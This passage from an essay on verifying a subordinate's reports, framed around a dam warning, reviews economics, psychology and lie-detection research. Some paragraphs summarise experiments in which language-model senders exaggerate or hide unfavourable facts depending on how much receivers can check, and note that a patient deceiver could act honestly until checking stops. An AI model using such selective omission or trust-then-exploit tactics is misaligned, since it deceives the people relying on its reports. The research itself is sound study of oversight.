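Economists call this unravelling. If the engineer could only make claims that the minister couldn't check, the minister would learn nothing about the severity, because the engineer always wants more money. With the test results, the minister learns the exact figure. The engineer's honesty makes no difference, because the minister believes the document and assumes the worst about anything missing. An engineer who announces a collapse but won't show readings that the minister knows exist has therefore given the minister a reason to doubt the announcement.

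The argument assumes that the minister can spend any amount. Titova and Zhang point out that it can fail if the receiver has only a few choices. Suppose the minister must either rebuild the dam or leave it alone, and wants to rebuild if the expected severity is at least 60. The engineer can prove that "the severity is at least 20" without giving the exact figure. The average over the range from 20 to 100 is 60, so the minister rebuilds. An engineer whose dam has a severity of 90 has no reason to be more precise, because the vague statement already gets the result they want. The minister therefore also rebuilds dams with severities between 20 and 60, which they would have left alone if they had known the truth.

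Evacuation is also a choice between two actions, so an engineer who wants the valley cleared needs to prove only enough to get the order. The engineer may show the minister a true and alarming reading and leave out the others that would put it in context. The minister can ask for the complete record and treat a refusal as evidence against the engineer's case.

Unravelling also requires the minister to know that the evidence exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody has tested the dam, and that the engineer can't prove this. Silence then counts less against the engineer. In equilibrium, an engineer whose test finds a severity above about 35 shows the result, while one with a lower result keeps quiet and receives 35, since the minister can't tell whether there was a test. A ministry could remove this excuse by making tests compulsory and keeping a public list of them, without knowing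 any of the results.

### When checking costs money

The minister can't check every report, so they need to choose which ones to check. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed contracts in which one side knows how well a venture has done and the other can find out only by paying for an inspection. If inspections can't be random, the best arrangement resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay in full. A borrower gains nothing by falsely claiming to be able to pay, so the lender doesn't need to check that claim.

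By the same logic, the ministry should check the reports that the engineer could gain from faking. If the engineer might invent failures, the ministry should check the alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 11,000 alarms in a million days. If the engineer might hide failures, the ministry has to check the other 989,000 or so days, which had no alarm. The engineer's known lies all denied faults, so the ministry may need to check this much larger set.

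Cheaper inspections may help, but they can also change what the subordinate reports. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a sender who wants a group of receivers to accept something. The sender chooses a public test in advance and can't lie about the result, but a more informative test costs more. After seeing the result, each receiver can pay to learn the truth. A receiver who checks after a good result may find a problem and refuse, while one who checks after a bad result may find no problem and accept. In the second case, the sender gains an acceptance without paying for a better test.

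Suppose an engineering department wants local officials to adopt a repair method that has a 20% chance of working. Each official wants to adopt it only if it is more likely than not to work, and a wrong decision costs the official 1. Checking costs each official a different amount, between 0 and 1. In the model, the department does best by running a public test that the method passes 40% of the time, with half of those passes correct. If the highest cost of checking falls to 0.5 and a public test is fairly expensive, the department does best by running no test.

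| | Expensive checks | Cheap checks |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who check | 20% | 40% |
| Officials who end up certain of the truth | 80% | 40% |
| Officials who decide wrongly | 10% | 12% |

Twice as many officials check, but they make worse decisions because their own checks don't make up for losing the public test, which had shown most of them for certain that the method didn't work. The officials are worse off on average, even after counting what they save on checking. The department also loses, because fewer officials adopt the method. Lukyanov and Safaryan also find that when public tests are cheap enough, easier checking can have the opposite effect and lead the sender to publish more. A ministry that buys its own instruments should therefore watch whether its engineers start reporting less. The model doesn't directly cover liars, because its sender never misreports a result.

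### Experiments with limited checks

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) studied senders who can lie, using language models as both senders and receivers. In their game, MixTalk, the sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a job applicant or a used car, and writes a message intended to make a good impression. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver may make only a few checks, each of which carries a penalty, and then has to guess all the facts. The sender incurs a penalty for every claim it makes, and a large one if a conclusive check shows that a claim is false.

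Five models played each other in both roles. Their spending on checking varied much more than the accuracy of their guesses. In the smaller game, GPT-4.1 mini spent at least twice as much as any other receiver and was no more accurate, so it finished with by far the worst score. In another test, Mahmud and colleagues gave a receiver a spending limit and guidance on what the most successful receivers had checked. In the larger game, its checking costs fell by about 19% and its overall score rose by about 6%.

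They also changed the rules for one pair of models. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing things but left out the unfavourable facts. The receiver's guesses were most accurate under this rule and least accurate with no checks. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result matches what disclosure theory predicts for a sender who expects checks.

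The receivers did not always draw the conclusion they should have, according to the theory. In the larger game, every sender left out at least half of the facts, weighted by how much each fact mattered to that sender. Yet three of the five receivers guessed about as favourably on the missing facts as they would have without any message. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since senders pay to make claims and might omit a fact to save money. But a minister who interpreted an engineer's silence so generously would give the engineer little reason to disclose anything bad.

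If every check has a price, the checks someone skips are a measure of trust. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used this idea in a game for four agents who must find a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle and can spend a coin to check another agent's answer. If an agent volunteers the right password, the survivors escape and keep their coins. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Three agents were copies of the same language model. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it gave wrong answers.

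Chen compared how often each model checked with and without memory of earlier games. When the fourth player was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less with memory. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, dropped from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped only from 6.2 to 5.7. When the fourth player sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, which checked the least. Almost all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered.

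After a failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed about 48% of its checks at the player who had made the mistake, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 28%. Without memory of earlier games, the figures were 7% and 3%. The two Claude models didn't single that player out. The timing of mistakes also mattered. When the scripted player failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that player in the games where the player was right. When the player failed in the first and fifth games instead, the figure was 24%.

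Chen ran each condition only five to ten times, and the game is designed to penalize delay, so the results don't show how much checking is right in other settings. They do illustrate the harm of checking for too long, a risk that a minister with a day to clear a valley also faces. But the scripted player made mistakes and had no motive to deceive. A patient enemy of the kind Sobel described would give right answers until the others stopped checking. The models that did best in Chen's game could be the easiest for such an enemy to exploit.

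### Who checks the checker

The main objection to replacing trust with checking is that it only changes whom the superior has to trust. A minister who sends an inspector because the engineer might lie now depends on the inspector, who might be lazy or an old friend of the engineer. Even if the minister relies on a pressure gauge instead, the engineer's own staff may have installed it. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, lists the auditors, examiners and police who are supposed to keep others honest, and asks whether each is trustworthy. She thinks there is no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians, and that even elaborate safeguards must in the end rest on trust.

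The best reply is that people can test a checker on other occasions. The ministry can lower the reservoir by exactly a metre and see whether the gauge shows the drop, although it can't cause the dam to fail just to find out whether the engineer would report it honestly. The ministry can also send the inspector to 50 structures that it already knows have faults, without saying which they are. If the inspector reports all 50, the ministry can be 95% confident that the inspector would miss fewer than about 6% of similar faults.

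Codebreaking also allowed this sort of test. The British wrote their double agents' reports, so they knew exactly what had been sent. When the Abwehr repeated one of these reports in the Enigma cipher, the known text helped the codebreakers and let them check that they had read the message correctly. After the war, the Allies went through German intelligence records to see what they had missed. According to Pearson, they found nothing that weakened their confidence.

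Tests in quiet times are more informative about a gauge than about a person. A gauge can't gain from an evacuation, so if it works in June it will probably work in March, unless the conditions are very different or someone tampers with it. An inspector may be careful on 50 practice inspections and still accept a bribe on the one that matters. Using an inspector therefore brings back the problem of incentives, but usually in a weaker form, because the ministry can choose someone from another region who won't know which dam to visit until the morning of the inspection.

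Using more than one checker helps if they are independent. If each of two inspectors has a 1% chance of being corrupt, for unrelated reasons, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are. If the same contractor would bribe either both or neither, the chance is still about 1%. O'Neill similarly says that reading extra copies of a newspaper doesn't make a story more credible. Checking the checkers never removes the need for trust, but it can leave the minister depending on something much less likely to fail than the engineer's honesty.

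O'Neill's other criticism is that checking can damage the work it is supposed to protect. In 2002 she described British hospitals that had reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest, and schools that had reason to choose easier examinations. She also said that police procedures for preparing cases had become so demanding that officers brought fewer criminals to court. A ministry that ranked its engineers by how few false alarms they raised would probably get fewer true alarms as well as fewer false ones.

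She also observed that people in Britain reported less trust in professionals as accountability grew. This is weaker evidence, partly for reasons she gives. People tell pollsters that they distrust doctors and then complain when their operations are delayed, so the polls may not measure whom they rely on. Audits may also have exposed failings that justified public worry. In her 2009 talk she accepted that malpractice and incompetence explained some of the decline.

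O'Neill still wants superiors to check. She argues that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, which means asking questions, going back to the source and testing its claims. She prefers what she calls intelligent accountability, in which people explain their work to independent judges with the time and experience to assess it. At the ministry, a few engineers from outside the dam department could read its instrument records every month and ask about anything odd. They would be much more likely than a minister to notice that a blocked pipe had sent a gauge off its scale.

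## Does lying in one setting predict lying in another?

Even a ministry that checks its engineers carefully will sometimes have to act on an unchecked report. The minister then needs to know how much an engineer's lies to the press should reduce trust in that engineer's warning to the ministry. People who would discount everything a liar tells them assume that dishonesty carries over from one listener to another, while those who think that lies have limits assume that it mostly doesn't.

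Psychologists and economists have tested whether people who lie in one setting are more likely to lie in another. They have also tested whether observers assume this, which is easy to confuse with the first question. Observers can overestimate or underestimate the link, so a minister's loss of confidence in an engineer isn't itself evidence that the engineer is unreliable.

### Schoolchildren who cheated

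In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat in tests and games and to keep money that wasn't theirs. According to *Moral Character* (2025), a review of the psychological research, the correlation between children's behavior in any two situations was only about 0.20. At 0, cheating in one situation would be no guide to cheating in the other, and at 1 it would be a perfect guide.

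Suppose 30% of children cheat in a spelling test, 30% cheat in a race, and the correlation between the two is 0.20. Of the children who cheated in the test, 44% would also cheat in the race, compared with 24% of the others. A child who cheated in the test would be nearly twice as likely to cheat in the race as one who didn't, but would still be more likely to run it honestly.

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation", as the philosopher John Doris quotes them in *Character and Consistency*. Their conclusion seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.20 isn't zero. But a correlation that low is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a single lie reveals what a person is like everywhere.

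### One act and many

Newer studies have found much more consistency. *Moral Character* describes one in which college students recorded their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. A student's behaviour at one time of day predicted their behaviour later that day, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.74. Each student's average behaviour over one half of the study predicted their average over the other half more strongly, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.97.

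Correlations between averages can be high even when those between single acts are low. Suppose a child's honesty on a given occasion depends partly on a lasting tendency and partly on things peculiar to that occasion, such as how hard the test is or whether the teacher has left the room. If the correlation between single acts is 0.20, the lasting tendency accounts for 20% of the variation and the occasion for the other 80%. Averaging over k occasions leaves the tendency as it was but divides the variation due to the occasion by k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore:

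0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

The correlation between an average of k acts and one new act is lower, because the new act still has all of its own accidents:

0.2 / √(0.2 + 0.8/k)

| Acts in each average (k) | Correlation with another average of k acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

A ministry choosing an engineer for a twenty-year post should look at the middle column, because the ministry will receive thousands of reports and wants most of them to be honest. The minister has one warning to judge, so the last column matters more. The correlation in that column can't rise above about 0.45, the square root of the 0.20 correlation between single acts, however many of the engineer's past acts the minister knows about. If the minister looks only at similar acts, such as earlier reports to the ministry, the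 correlation between single acts may be higher. At 0.5, for example, the limit would be about 0.71.

The students' figures may also overstate how consistent people are, because the students rated themselves, and those who think of themselves as honest may record an honest day whatever they did. Doris cites a review that found little or no correlation between what people report about their traits and how they behave. Another study in *Moral Character* avoided this problem by having coders classify snippets of people's recorded speech, and it found correlations above 0.47. But the examples given are empathy, gratitude, blame and condescension, and people can be consistent in these without being consistently truthful.

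### The dispute over character

The psychologist Walter Mischel started a long argument in 1968 by calling the usual idea of broad personality traits "untenable", because nobody had shown that people behave as consistently as it requires. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) turned this into an argument against theories of ethics that depend on virtues such as honesty and courage. Doris used an experiment in which a stranger dropped papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin slot helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't found one.

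Doris accepts that people behave consistently when the same situation recurs. He calls these narrow habits local traits, and thinks that one person is often disposed to be honest in some settings and dishonest in others. This is close to the view that a person's lying can have known limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of a person who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers. Most people wouldn't call her honest, but her friends could still rely on what she tells them.

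Doris's theory is less reassuring for the minister than it first seems. If finding a dime can change whether someone helps, a small difference between today's report and earlier ones might change whether the engineer tells the truth. Doris also thinks it is often safest to predict that a person will do what most people would do in the same situation. On this view, the minister should start from how often dam engineers raise false alarms and adjust that figure only modestly for this engineer's record.

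The evidence for Doris's view is weaker on lying than on helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that he and his ally Gilbert Harman concentrated on compassion because psychologists had studied it most, and expected other virtues to turn out the same way. It also reports problems replicating the phone-booth result, although other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. The philosopher Christian Miller takes a middle position. He thinks most people have broad traits that are neither virtues nor vices, because they combine good and bad dispositions.

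Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had misread him as denying that people are consistent at all. He and his colleagues later looked for consistency in "if-then" patterns. At a summer camp, they recorded how children behaved when another child teased them, when another child approached them and when an adult warned them. A child might be aggressive in one of these situations and not in another, and the pattern differed from child to child.

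On this account, a person's behavior depends on how the situation looks to them. Someone may respond defensively to criticism both at the office and at a bowling alley, though an observer would see little in common between the two settings. An engineer who lies to journalists may likewise be responding to the threat of blame, and the minister could also blame the engineer.

### Cheating in experiments and at work

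Economists have tested whether people who cheat in an experiment also break rules outside it. In one study, described by Joshua Howgego for the news site SciDev.Net, 165 government nurses in India each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, with sweets as the reward. The economists then checked whether the reported scores were related to fraudulent absence from work.

Nurses who scored above the median on a task used to detect cheating were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent than those who scored below it, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013). The published version, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017), concludes that cheating on the task predicts corrupt behaviour by civil servants. Wang told the newspaper that the results don't necessarily apply outside India.

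This is a small difference. If lying to the press raised an engineer's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.071%, the probability of failure given a warning would fall only from 8.3% to about 7.8%. But the real link between cheating and absence is probably stronger than the 7.1% figure, because each nurse's score depended partly on luck, and so some honest nurses finished above the median and some cheats below it. The minister knows for certain that the engineer lied and doesn't have to infer it from a dice score.

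Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, studied 279 users of public transport in Lyon. The passengers rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. They also played a game in which they could buy a ticket for an imaginary bus or ride without one. Afterwards, the experimenters offered a new ticket to anyone who could show a validated one, to find out who had travelled without paying. Passengers without a valid ticket were more likely to lie as much as possible about the die. The researchers repeated the study with students, deliberately overpaying them to see who would point out the error, and again found a link between cheating inside and outside the laboratory.

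Their other results suggest that the same person's honesty can change quickly. Fare dodgers who had just paid a fine were more honest about the die than other fare dodgers, but no more honest in the bus game. People who had no ticket but said they never dodged fares cheated less in the bus game, where the experimenters could check their choices later. Dai and colleagues think these people cared about how they looked to others. An engineer who cares about their reputation may similarly be more careful with a minister who can read the instrument records than with a reporter who can't.

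Dai and colleagues also review related studies. In one, prisoners who cheated more in a coin-tossing task had committed more offences in prison. In another, cheating at coin tossing predicted misbehaviour among school pupils. But a third study found little connection between how market traders cheated in an abstract laboratory task and how they cheated in the market. It had only 17 dishonest sellers, so it could easily have missed a moderate connection.

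A study of bank employees is perhaps more relevant to an engineer who lied while speaking for a ministry. The employees cheated more at coin tossing when the experimenters first reminded them of their profession. If a professional role can make people less honest, some of the engineer's dishonesty may come from the job of ministry spokesman. The minister would then want to know whether the engineer gave the warning as a spokesman or as an engineer.

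Together, these studies give good reason to think that lies to one audience are at least some evidence about lies to another. But most of them compare one kind of petty cheating with another. Dodging a fare and misreporting a die roll both take a little money from an organisation that will barely notice. Falsely telling a minister that thousands of people are about to drown is a very different act, and someone who does one might not be tempted by the other.

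### The US Army's false routine reports

In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College describe Army officers who routinely lie in one kind of report, certifying that their units have met requirements when they haven't. An earlier Army study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days. Because nobody could complete it all, many officers signed for training that never took place. The superiors who received these reports had often signed similar ones.

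A lie that nearly everyone tells reveals very little about the person telling it. Suppose that 90% of officers sign false training records, and that 5% would falsify a report about a serious danger. Even if all of the 5% also sign false training records, only about 5.6% of the officers who sign them would falsify a report about a serious danger. Learning that an officer has signed a false training record should therefore hardly change a superior's opinion of that officer. Doris makes the related point that behaviour most people would show in a situation isn't good evidence of any one person's traits.

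Wong and Gerras were more worried that false reporting changes the people who do it. They argue that officers grow numb to it, until signing a false form no longer feels like lying. One officer described falsifying how far someone had been from an explosion in a report on a possible brain injury. That could have affected the person's medical care, so the habit isn't confined to trivial paperwork.

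But Wong and Gerras relied on officers' accounts and did not compare how often the same officers falsified trivial and important reports. Officers who invent training sessions may still report every attack accurately, because other soldiers' lives depend on it. The false training records, like the engineer's denials to the press, also made things look better than they were, so they give less reason to doubt a report of disaster than a report that everything is in order.

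### How people treat someone who has lied

People don't always trust a liar less, whether or not one lie predicts another. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) tested this in *Prosocial lies* with a coin-tossing game. A sender saw how a coin had landed and sent a report to a receiver, who then guessed the outcome. If the receiver guessed correctly, the sender got $2 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver guessed wrongly, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver $1. A lie therefore cost the sender 25 cents and would probably help the receiver. Participants learned what the sender had done, then decided whether to keep a dollar or pass it to the sender. If they passed it, it became $3, and the sender could keep it all or return half.

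Levine and Schweitzer varied the payments and whether participants had heard the lie themselves. They also ran a game called Rely-or-Verify, in which the other player says whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even and gains by lying successfully. The participant gets $1.50 for relying on a true statement, nothing for relying on a false one and $1 for checking. On average, relying pays more than checking only if the statement has more than a two-thirds chance of being true.

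| What the participants learned, and what they then did | Number of participants | Trusted an honest sender | Trusted a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender was truthful or lied to them, at a cost to the sender; pass money | 121 | 32% | 56% |
| Sender was truthful or lied to someone else, at a cost to the sender; pass money | 257 | 21% | 39% |
| Sender was truthful or lied to someone else, at no cost or for a gain; pass money | 293 | 37% | 63% |
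| Sender was truthful or lied to help someone, four times; pass money | 262 | 40% | 57% |
| Sender was truthful or lied to help someone, four times; rely on a statement | 195 | 57% | 37% |

In every case in the table, telling the truth had left the receiver worse off, so participants were comparing a kind liar with an unkind truth-teller. When Levine and Schweitzer separated kindness from honesty in a study of 312 people, 47% passed money to generous senders and 25% to selfish ones. Whether the sender had lied made almost no difference. In a larger study of 974 people, 69% passed money to generous senders and 25% to selfish ones. When participants didn't know what the sender had done, 47% passed money.

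The last row of the table is closest to the minister's decision, because participants had to decide whether a statement was true. They relied less on people who had told helpful lies, even though other participants had trusted the same sort of people with money. But the 37% who relied on them is close to the 31% who relied on a stranger in a pilot study. A record of helpful lies seems to have left senders about as credible as strangers, while a record of honesty made them much more credible.

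The engineer may have lied to reporters to protect the ministry, and the minister may feel grateful. These results suggest that gratitude could lead the minister to give the engineer more money or responsibility, but it wouldn't necessarily make the engineer's statements more believable. Levine and Schweitzer also cite research showing high trust inside criminal groups, whose members protect one another while deceiving outsiders. Such loyalty is a reason to expect help, but a loyal engineer might still lie to the minister for the minister's own good.

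Levine and Schweitzer's experiment doesn't show whether people who tell helpful lies also lie more for profit, because the other player was a confederate. The participants' wariness was still reasonable. The honest senders had twice told the truth when lying would have paid them more, which is good evidence about whether they would lie for money now.

Selfish lies do more lasting damage to trust. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had people play a money-passing game repeatedly with a partner who at first kept the money. Trust recovered when the partner then behaved well for several rounds. But if the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a promise to change. The game was too short to show that the damage is permanent. Levine and Schweitzer also point out that the lies were selfish as well as dishonest, so the experiment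 can't show how much of the damage came from the dishonesty.

Observers seem to form broad opinions from moral traits. In experiments reviewed in *Moral Character*, people's overall impression of someone depended much more on whether that person was moral than on whether they were sociable or competent. Participants even preferred an immoral person to be incompetent, presumably because incompetence would limit the harm that person could do. A minister who considers the engineer dishonest may therefore find the engineer's expertise alarming, even though it makes honest mistakes less likely.

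### Monkeys that stop listening

Vervet monkeys also learn to ignore unreliable callers, and experiments with them show one way a listener can limit distrust. When a rival group approaches, vervets make a long trill called a "wrr". If the encounter becomes more aggressive, they often make a harsher call, a "chutter". In *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) describe repeatedly playing a recording of one monkey's call when there was nothing to call about.

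Vervet monkeys that had gradually learned to ignore one animal's wrr also largely ignored the same animal's chutter, which sounds different but has a similar meaning. But those that had learned to ignore an animal's leopard alarm still responded strongly to its eagle alarm. Leopards and eagles both kill vervets, so the difference can't simply be that the monkeys took only deadly threats seriously.

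The distrust also applied only to one caller. The Open University's *Studying mammals* reports that a group that had stopped responding to one monkey's chutter reacted at once to another's. Vervets also allow for inexperience. Infants give eagle alarms for many harmless birds, and adults look around before reacting to a young monkey's call but respond to another adult's immediately.

A minister who copied the vervets would discount an engineer's reports about one kind of danger after several false ones, but would still listen to the engineer about another kind. The legal maxim that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything doesn't make this distinction. The vervets' approach gives the minister no reason to ignore the dam warning, since the engineer has never raised a false alarm about a collapse.

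But the experiments don't show whether the vervets' response is the best one. A monkey that signals rivals when there are none might well be a poor judge of eagles too. Cheney and Seyfarth also found no evidence that monkeys attribute beliefs to one another, so the listeners, who had learned that a call was unreliable, were probably not treating the caller as a liar. The minister also has to consider the caller's reasons, because someone who wanted to deceive could switch to a kind of alarm that listeners still believed.

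### A rare warning at extreme stakes

All of this research depends on behaviour that is common enough to measure. Many nurses miss work, so researchers can compare their absences with their dice scores. But hardly anyone has given a false warning of imminent dam failure, so researchers can't test whether people who lie to the press are more likely to give one.

There is a limit to how much the minister could learn from an engineer's lies to the press. Suppose 30% of dam engineers would lie to reporters about faults, and engineers overall raise a false alarm on 1% of sound days. Even if all the false alarms came from the engineers who lie to reporters, those engineers would raise one on only 3.3% of sound days. A warning from one of them would then mean about a 2.6% probability of failure, compared with 8.3% if the minister knew nothing about the engineer. If lying to the press went with a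 false-alarm rate about 50% higher, as cheating in the spelling test did with the rate of cheating in the race, the probability would be about 5.8%.

The limit is much looser if the known lie is unusual. If only 2% of engineers would lie to reporters, and they gave all the false alarms, their false-alarm rate would be 50%, and the probability of failure after a warning from one of them would be only about 0.2%. So it would help the minister to find out what other engineers did when reporters asked them about faults.

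The difference in stakes is a harder problem. Participants in the trust experiments risked a few dollars at most, and passengers in Lyon saved the price of a ticket. Someone who lies easily about small things might be unwilling to cause the harm of a needless evacuation. But the chance to save a whole department is far more tempting than anything the experimenters offered. Someone like the patient enemy in Sobel's model would behave honestly in all of these experiments and lie only when the stakes were this high.

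The observers in the experiments also had an easier choice than the minister. In Rely-or-Verify, they could always pay a small, fixed price to learn the truth, and they risked only money. The minister has no such option, and either mistake could get people killed.

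## Can the report itself show whether it is a lie?

The engineer's past lies are only a rough guide to whether today's warning is true, so the minister may look for signs of a lie in the warning itself. Most people would start by watching the engineer's face.

### Demeanour

The philosopher Peter Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes a survey that asked people in 75 countries how they can tell when someone is lying. About 64% said that liars look away, and 28% said that liars are nervous. Fewer than 1% mentioned a motive to lie. The usual explanation for these signs is that liars feel guilty and fear discovery, and that these feelings show.

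Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. The judges averaged 54%, correctly classifying 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Police officers, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to liars did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Judges who could only see the speakers scored about 50.5%, while those who could only hear them scored 53%.

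On these figures, the minister can learn very little from how sincere a subordinate seems. An impression of sincerity has a likelihood ratio of 61 to 53, or about 1.15, and an impression of insincerity has a ratio of 39 to 47, or about 0.83. For the engineer whose false-alarm rate is 1%, a warning makes failure about 8.3% likely. If all the false alarms are lies, that probability rises to 9.4% when the engineer seems sincere and falls to 7.0% when the engineer seems insincere. If some of the false alarms are honest mistakes, the engineer's manner matters even less.

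An honest engineer may also look dishonest because so much depends on the warning. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong motive to be believed appear less truthful whether or not they are lying. When judges could see speakers but not hear them, they classified motivated speakers as truthful 47% of the time and other speakers 54% of the time. The engineer may not expect this sort of difficulty and may overestimate how clearly their honesty shows. In *Why don't people lie more*, students recorded one true and one false video about a news event. They expected viewers to believe the true ones 67% of the time and the false ones 51% of the time, but viewers could hardly tell them apart. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so stumbling over the technical explanation could make the engineer look even less honest.

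Elizabeth Fricker objected that laboratory lies may not resemble real ones, because someone who lies on an experimenter's instructions has little to feel guilty about. Graham replies that the research also includes lies by criminal suspects. He also describes an experiment by Timothy Levine that meets the objection more directly, because the students who lied had chosen to and had something to hide. Students answered quiz questions for money. An experimenter left the room in an apparent emergency, and a partner secretly working for Levine pointed out that the answers were in a folder. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those later denied it.

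Another 127 students watched recordings of the interviews. They judged 56% of the honest denials correctly and 53% of the false ones. They also judged 95% of the true confessions correctly, but only 12% of the false confessions that Levine had asked honest students to record. The viewers were probably relying on what the students said rather than how they said it, since people seldom confess to cheating they haven't done.

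Levine also found that some people look honest whether or not they are, while others look dishonest even when telling the truth. People who are easy to catch may learn not to lie, so those who keep lying are likely to be the convincing ones. An engineer who has misled reporters several times is therefore particularly hard to judge by appearances. Software may not help much. Markowitz and Levine (2025) had the AI model Gemini 1.5 Flash judge people's honesty in the 12 studies reported in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, and its best accuracy was 57.7%. More recent models may do better.

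Graham thinks these results undermine theories of testimony that rely on hearers noticing insincerity. In much of her work, Fricker argued that hearers can monitor speakers for signs of lying, almost as they perceive colours or sounds. This ability would give hearers a reason to trust a speaker that didn't depend on anyone else's testimony, which is what a reductionist needs, and hearers who didn't use it would be gullible. Graham replies that hearers lack this ability. He adds that people on average report telling only one or two lies a day, and that a small number of prolific liars tell most of them, so an unguarded hearer would be deceived less often than Fricker supposes.

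Fricker replied that hearers can also use a speaker's record and motives and the plausibility of the claim. Graham accepts this, but points out that such evidence often comes from other people's testimony and isn't always available. His criticism seems right about conversations with strangers. It is less of a problem for a minister who has years of files on the engineer. But the low average rate of lying gives the minister no reason to trust an engineer who is already known to have lied.

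People rarely discover a lie from the liar's behaviour. Graham cites a study in which Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students how they had found out about a recent lie. Of these students, 32% had learned of it from other people, 18% from physical evidence and 14% from the liar's confession. Only 2% mentioned the liar's behaviour. These percentages are rough, since the students could recall only lies that they had eventually discovered. Only about a quarter of the lies came to light within a day, which is all the time the minister has.

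### Details that someone could check

Psychologists have had somewhat more success with the content of what people say. One method, the verifiability approach, starts from the dilemma that details make a liar's story more believable, but an investigator can check some of them. A liar may therefore give plenty of details but avoid any that could expose the lie. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary, which is much harder to check than a claim to have been on the number 25 bus. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, checkable details include activities with named people, events on camera, and anything that leaves a trace, such as a phone call or a receipt.

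Two reviews of the experiments found that truthful people gave more checkable details than liars. The average difference was 0.49 standard deviations across 28 comparisons in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), and 0.42 across 20 in Palena and Caso's *The Verifiability Approach* (2021). The number of uncheckable details didn't distinguish liars from truthful people, so a long and vivid story doesn't prove that the person telling it is honest.

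A difference of 0.49 standard deviations is real but small. If the numbers of checkable details in true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would classify about 60% of statements correctly. A warning with more checkable details than the cut-off would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and every false alarm is a lie, that warning would raise the probability of failure from 8.3% to about 12%, while one below the cut-off would lower it to about 5.7%. Counting details is better than watching the engineer's face, but it would seldom settle whether to evacuate.

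The method works better when the interviewer asks for details that someone could check. Truthful people add more of these details when asked than liars do. The minister could ask the engineer which gauge gave the reading, at what time, and who else was in the control room. The answers would also help later inquiries.

There are several reasons not to rely on the method too much, however:

- The difference was smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible, which the engineer certainly has.
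- Researchers usually transcribe interviews and count the details. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* points out that this is impractical when someone has to decide urgently, as in an interview at a border.
- Liars avoid checkable details because they fear a check. An engineer who knows that nobody can reach the dam in time might happily name a gauge and invent its reading.
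- An engineer who has misread a faulty gauge will describe it as fully as an honest engineer with a good one. The approach looks for lies and can't detect mistakes.

The approach is also little help with someone like the Keeper in Yudkowsky's story, who withholds all details for a stated reason.

### Hume, Laplace and the improbable report

The minister may be worried more by the claim itself than by the engineer's manner or lack of detail, because dams hardly ever fail. David Hume reasoned this way about miracles in 1748. He argued that a miracle goes against all ordinary experience, while false testimony is quite common, so nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless its being false would be even more miraculous. People often reduce this to the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which Palonen (2016) calls dangerously ill-defined in *A Bayesian baseline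 for belief in uncommon events*.

Richard Price, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume, pointed out that people believe newspapers about lottery results. They are right to do so, even though the odds against any particular number may be far greater than the odds against a misprint. This example counts against a crude version of Hume's argument, which would compare the chance of the event with the chance that the witness is wrong. On that version, if dams like this one fail on 1 day in 1,000 and the engineer is wrong 1 time in 10, the minister would dismiss the engineer's warning.

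The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described two cases that show when the crude comparison works. In both, the witness is right 9 times in 10, and the reported event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

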